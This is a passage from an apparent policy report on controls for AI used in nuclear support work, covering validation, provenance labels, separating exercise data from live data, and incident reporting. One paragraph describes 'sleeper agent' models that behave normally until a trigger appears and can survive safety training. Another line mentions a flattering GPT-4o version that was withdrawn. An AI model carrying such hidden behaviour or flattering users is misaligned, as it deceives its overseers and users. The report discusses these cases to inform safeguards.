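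The Pentagon's instruction on modelling and simulation applies directly to support functions. It requires staff to verify and validate a model for its intended use, and an official to accredit it by certifying that it is acceptable for that use. This covers attack models and perhaps an LLM that plays an adversary. Compliance is doubtful, since Probasco and colleagues cited research that found few adequately validated military models outside physics. Accreditation is also poorly suited to chatbots, because it applies to a stated use, and anyone can give a chatbot a new use by typing a different question.

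The warhead laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so they have their own rules. The most specific public rule is still the statement in NNSA's 2023 strategy that high-consequence decisions require either validated solutions or a human in the loop.

Existing rules fit the new problems posed by AI most closely in intelligence analysis. After intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, Congress demanded formal standards for analysis, which the intelligence community set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A companion directive requires them to cite sources in finished reports. A summary that turned "more likely delivered parts" into "warheads probably arrived" would fail these standards.

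However, the standards govern intelligence reports and do much less to constrain a war-game designer who copies a line from one. They also depend on people to apply them. In the case of the Chinese ship, AI produced both the false claim and the official format, so the report looked as if it had met the standards.

### Britain and other nuclear-armed states

At a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In its defence AI strategy that year, Britain also promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in strategic systems.

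Britain also has a general rulebook on defence AI, Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It makes senior people responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and is not limited to weapons. As written, it appears to cover nuclear training and war games better than the American directive does, though there is little public evidence of how the ministry applies it to either.

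The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) reports that 60 countries, including Britain, France and the United States, signed a statement on the subject in 2024. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting counted four of the five major nuclear powers, all but Russia, as having made such statements. China made its statement in a declaration with the United States.

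None of these governments has publicly explained which support work "informing" covers. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop". SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) recommends moving the discussion beyond the human in the loop to exactly how much control people need.

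### Suppliers' contract limits

A company could in principle refuse to let its model do nuclear work, but American policy has moved against such limits. Liang reports that in January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because the company would not drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

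The dispute was not about training or analysis. Anthropic's limits would still have allowed an analyst to use Claude to summarise reports on Chinese missiles.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps validation because an office can be more confident that the model it tested in March is the one it has in June. But it also means that a supplier that finds a serious fault needs the government's approval to repair it, whereas OpenAI needed nobody's permission to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

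### What has changed since the 2025 workshop

The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2025 that participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for assessing AI in NC3, or for comparing it with changes that didn't involve AI. That claim was slightly too strong, since the 2024 framework and section 1638 were already in force, but neither gave officials a way to compare proposals.

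By October 2026, the government had ordered general methods for assessing and testing military and intelligence AI, and had cancelled the framework that contained an explicit nuclear prohibition. It has published no metrics specific to NC3 or its support functions. The participants' central finding therefore still holds as far as outsiders can tell, although classified guidance may exist.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a framework that accounts for weaknesses in the AI systems themselves, since earlier research had concentrated on the balance between states. An article in War on the Rocks proposes setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. That could work for launch equipment, whose failure rates engineers can estimate. But nobody could calculate how much a mistake in a summary used in a war game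 adds to the probability of a launch two years later.

### Provenance labels

The junior analyst in the truck example had no way to see that all four documents were based on one set of photographs. A provenance label could have shown this in the search tool if it had stayed attached to the claim and recorded the original evidence, the model that reworded it and the person who checked the result.

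The Pentagon already requires something similar for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code. AI-written code counts as unverified, and a person must approve any change AI makes to a safety-critical function. No comparable public rule covers AI-written prose, which is harder to test than code.

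No trial seems to have tested whether such labels stop errors from spreading through military documents. The evidence for them comes from past failures. Before the Iraq war, officials would have known which assessments to withdraw if they had had a record of which ones relied on the defector with the fabrication warning.

Labels that record a document's sources and any use of AI take staff time, and a careless one could expose a secret source. For readers without the right clearance, a label could still give the number of independent sources. A label fails most simply when someone copies a sentence without it, so software should attach the label to the text itself. If almost every document is marked "AI-assisted", readers will stop noticing the mark.

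Better classification would help more readers open the original documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that on 5 October 2026 the deputy secretary ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying documents, partly because wrong classifications trap data in separate systems. The trial could make it quicker to reach the evidence behind a summary, but it also adds another AI to the process. If that AI wrongly restricted a source report, planners who relied on a summary of it might lose their only means of checking the summary.

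### Separating exercise data from live data

The measure with the strongest nuclear precedent is a barrier between simulated and real information, such as NORAD's separate test facility. These barriers are expensive because they require duplicate equipment, and they make exercises less realistic when crews can't train on the systems they would use in a war.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting raised the idea of keeping agents from spreading by air-gapping AI, which means running it on computers with no connection to other systems. Even with an air gap, a person could read an exercise report on one system and type its conclusion into another.

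The weak point in separating simulated from real data today is probably the archive. A command could keep simulated missile tracks out of its warning computers and still store exercise scripts beside intelligence reports, where an LLM search tool would treat both as evidence. A complete barrier has to cover search tools as well as sensors. Policy is moving toward less separation, since NSPM-11 orders the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy to start exchanging AI data and models across separate networks.

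### Independent validation

People who built or bought a tool have an interest in believing that it works, so someone else should test it. Independent testing addresses errors in the tool itself, such as a detector that fails in snow or a surrogate model that fails outside its range. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office test autonomous weapons and related military AI. Liang notes that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

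To be 95% confident that a tool is wrong less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 representative cases without a single error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and they have to start again if the supplier replaces the model. They can collect that many satellite images or summaries, but not that many nuclear crises, so they couldn't validate an LLM's forecast of a limited nuclear war in this way, whatever their budget.

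Tests can also miss deliberate sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models altered to behave normally until a trigger appears. Researchers have produced such models in experiments, and some kept the hidden behaviour through standard safety measures. Realistic test ranges would help, and NSPM-11 calls for one, subject to funding from Congress.

### Different models for cross-checks

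A second model is meant to catch mistakes that are specific to the first. The Pentagon has the means to make this check. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. These agreements provide fewer than eight independent opinions, however, because some of the companies may supply computing services instead of models of their own, and in Kohli's test nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

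NSPM-11 encourages the use of several suppliers, but mainly so that no single company can cut the military off. A department that wanted suppliers whose models make different mistakes would have to test the models on its own material to see which mistakes they share, and might well choose a weaker model as the checker. This requires extra computing and testing. The greater danger is that staff may skip the photographs when two models agree. When a second kind of evidence exists, it is usually a better check than a second model.

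### Drills without AI

Regular practice without the tool addresses deskilling and prepares an office for the day the tool is unavailable. As a precedent, the US Naval Academy had dropped lessons in navigating by the stars but brought them back in 2015, partly because an adversary might disable satellite navigation. That decision is evidence that a military institution will devote training time to keeping an old skill, although it does not establish how much practice is enough.

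The direct loss of time is small. If AI saves an analyst two hours a day, working without it one day in 20 gives up 5% of the savings. Units with unfilled posts, such as those in the nuclear career fields that Davis described, may find it difficult to spare even that day.

A drill without the AI tool is of little use if staff postpone their hard cases until the tool is available again. Managers should choose the cases in advance, include ambiguous ones and compare the results with earlier drills. Instructors and reviewers should also take part, because they are expected to notice when the AI makes mistakes.

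### Incident reporting

The best argument for shared reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to other airlines. The government then set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA since 1976, that gives pilots who report their mistakes some protection from penalties.

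In nuclear support functions too, an analyst in one command may discover a recurring model error that later misleads a planner in another. Under both the House and Senate bills, the Pentagon would collect reports of AI failures from across the department. Neither bill is law, and a Pentagon programme might not include the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories, which use some of the same commercial models. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but none of the orders in its public text uses the term.

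A reporting system needs analysts with high clearances and enough time to read the reports. It fails if people expect to be blamed, a risk that Sagan found in the nuclear forces' own records. It also can't capture an error that nobody has noticed, so a year with few reports may mean that the tools are working well or that staff have stopped checking them. The public learned about the Chinese ship only through the press, which is a poor substitute for a reporting system.

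### Authority to withdraw a tool

Finding a fault in an AI tool is of little use unless someone has the authority to switch it off. Nuclear organisations have accepted this principle for people and units. In August 2007 a B-52 crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and the Air Force then suspended the responsible wing's certification for its wartime mission until the wing passed new inspections.

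NSPM-11 requires the ability to take corrective action on AI in support functions but does not name an official who must take it. A commander whose staff depend on a tool has a motive to delay corrective action. An officer outside the commander's chain of command, with the power to suspend the tool and no stake in its success, would decide more freely. But that officer could be too cautious and suspend a useful tool over a minor fault.

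To withdraw a faulty AI tool, an office needs staff who can do the work by hand and a way to trace what the tool has already produced. Without such staff, the commander will find it easier to tolerate the fault than to interrupt the work. Switching off a faulty summariser leaves its old summaries in the archive, and without provenance labels nobody can find the plans that used them.

### The case against heavy controls

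AI can prevent some of the accidents that nuclear organisations fear. Agahi suggests that it could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual readings, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. Failed equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so these checks would improve safety. Some specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting also thought that AI could offset human bias. While an agency spends three years validating a good detector, its analysts miss launchers that the detector would have found.

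NSPM-11 likewise criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. The House shares some of that impatience. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the bill combines incident reporting with a plan to deploy new models faster. Heavy controls can also drive staff to unapproved tools, which leave worse records than approved ones. As Perrow argued, added safeguards can also confuse a system's operators.

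These are good arguments against applying the strictest controls everywhere, but they are much weaker against controls that depend on how a product is used. The reviewer in the earlier example could check only 15 of 40 summaries a week. If five of the 40 went into a plan, a war game or an exercise, full checks on those five would take ten of the reviewer's 30 hours, and the rest could circulate with a label. The office would keep most of the time it had saved, provided the reviewer checked each summary when someone wanted to reuse it, since its author can't know in advance how it will be used.

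The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with simpler upgrades or changes in doctrine, because some of these would achieve as much at lower risk. For instance, after the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD changed the format of the messages it used to check its communication lines, a fix that required no AI.

### Where the gaps are

The table sets the main failures against American rules as they stood in October 2026 and the measures most likely to help.

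| Failure | Existing rule that reaches it | Most useful measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills with too few ambiguous cases | Only NSPM-11's general duty to test AI | Independent validation of the whole set of drills | No public standard for the mix of cases |
| Simulated data in a live system | NORAD's rules since 1979 | Separate systems, plus labels that live computers reject | Archives and search tools that hold both kinds of document |
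| Surrogate model used outside its range | NNSA's 2023 strategy: validated solutions or a human in the loop | Independent validation | The human may not know the range |
| LLM that misrepresents an adversary in a war game | Simulation accreditation, if officials apply it to LLMs | Several models, with specialists to judge the results | No real nuclear crises to test against |
| Overstated or misattributed intelligence | Analytic standards | Provenance labels | Weak hold on copies outside intelligence reports |
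| Staff who accept wrong output | Promises of a human in the loop, for "critical" actions | A reviewer with the sources and the skill to check them | No test of the human's ability to find errors |
| One claim counted as several | Sourcing rules for finished intelligence | Labels that lead back to the original evidence | War-game reports, plans and exercises |
| The same mistake in several models | None specific; NSPM-11 favours multiple suppliers for other reasons | A different kind of evidence, or models with different errors | No public measurements on classified material |
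| Lost skills | None specific; the Senate draft would order a study | Drills without AI | No required frequency or standard |
| A faulty tool that stays in use | NSPM-11's general duty of controllability | Incident reports and an independent power to withdraw | No named official, and no duty to trace old output |
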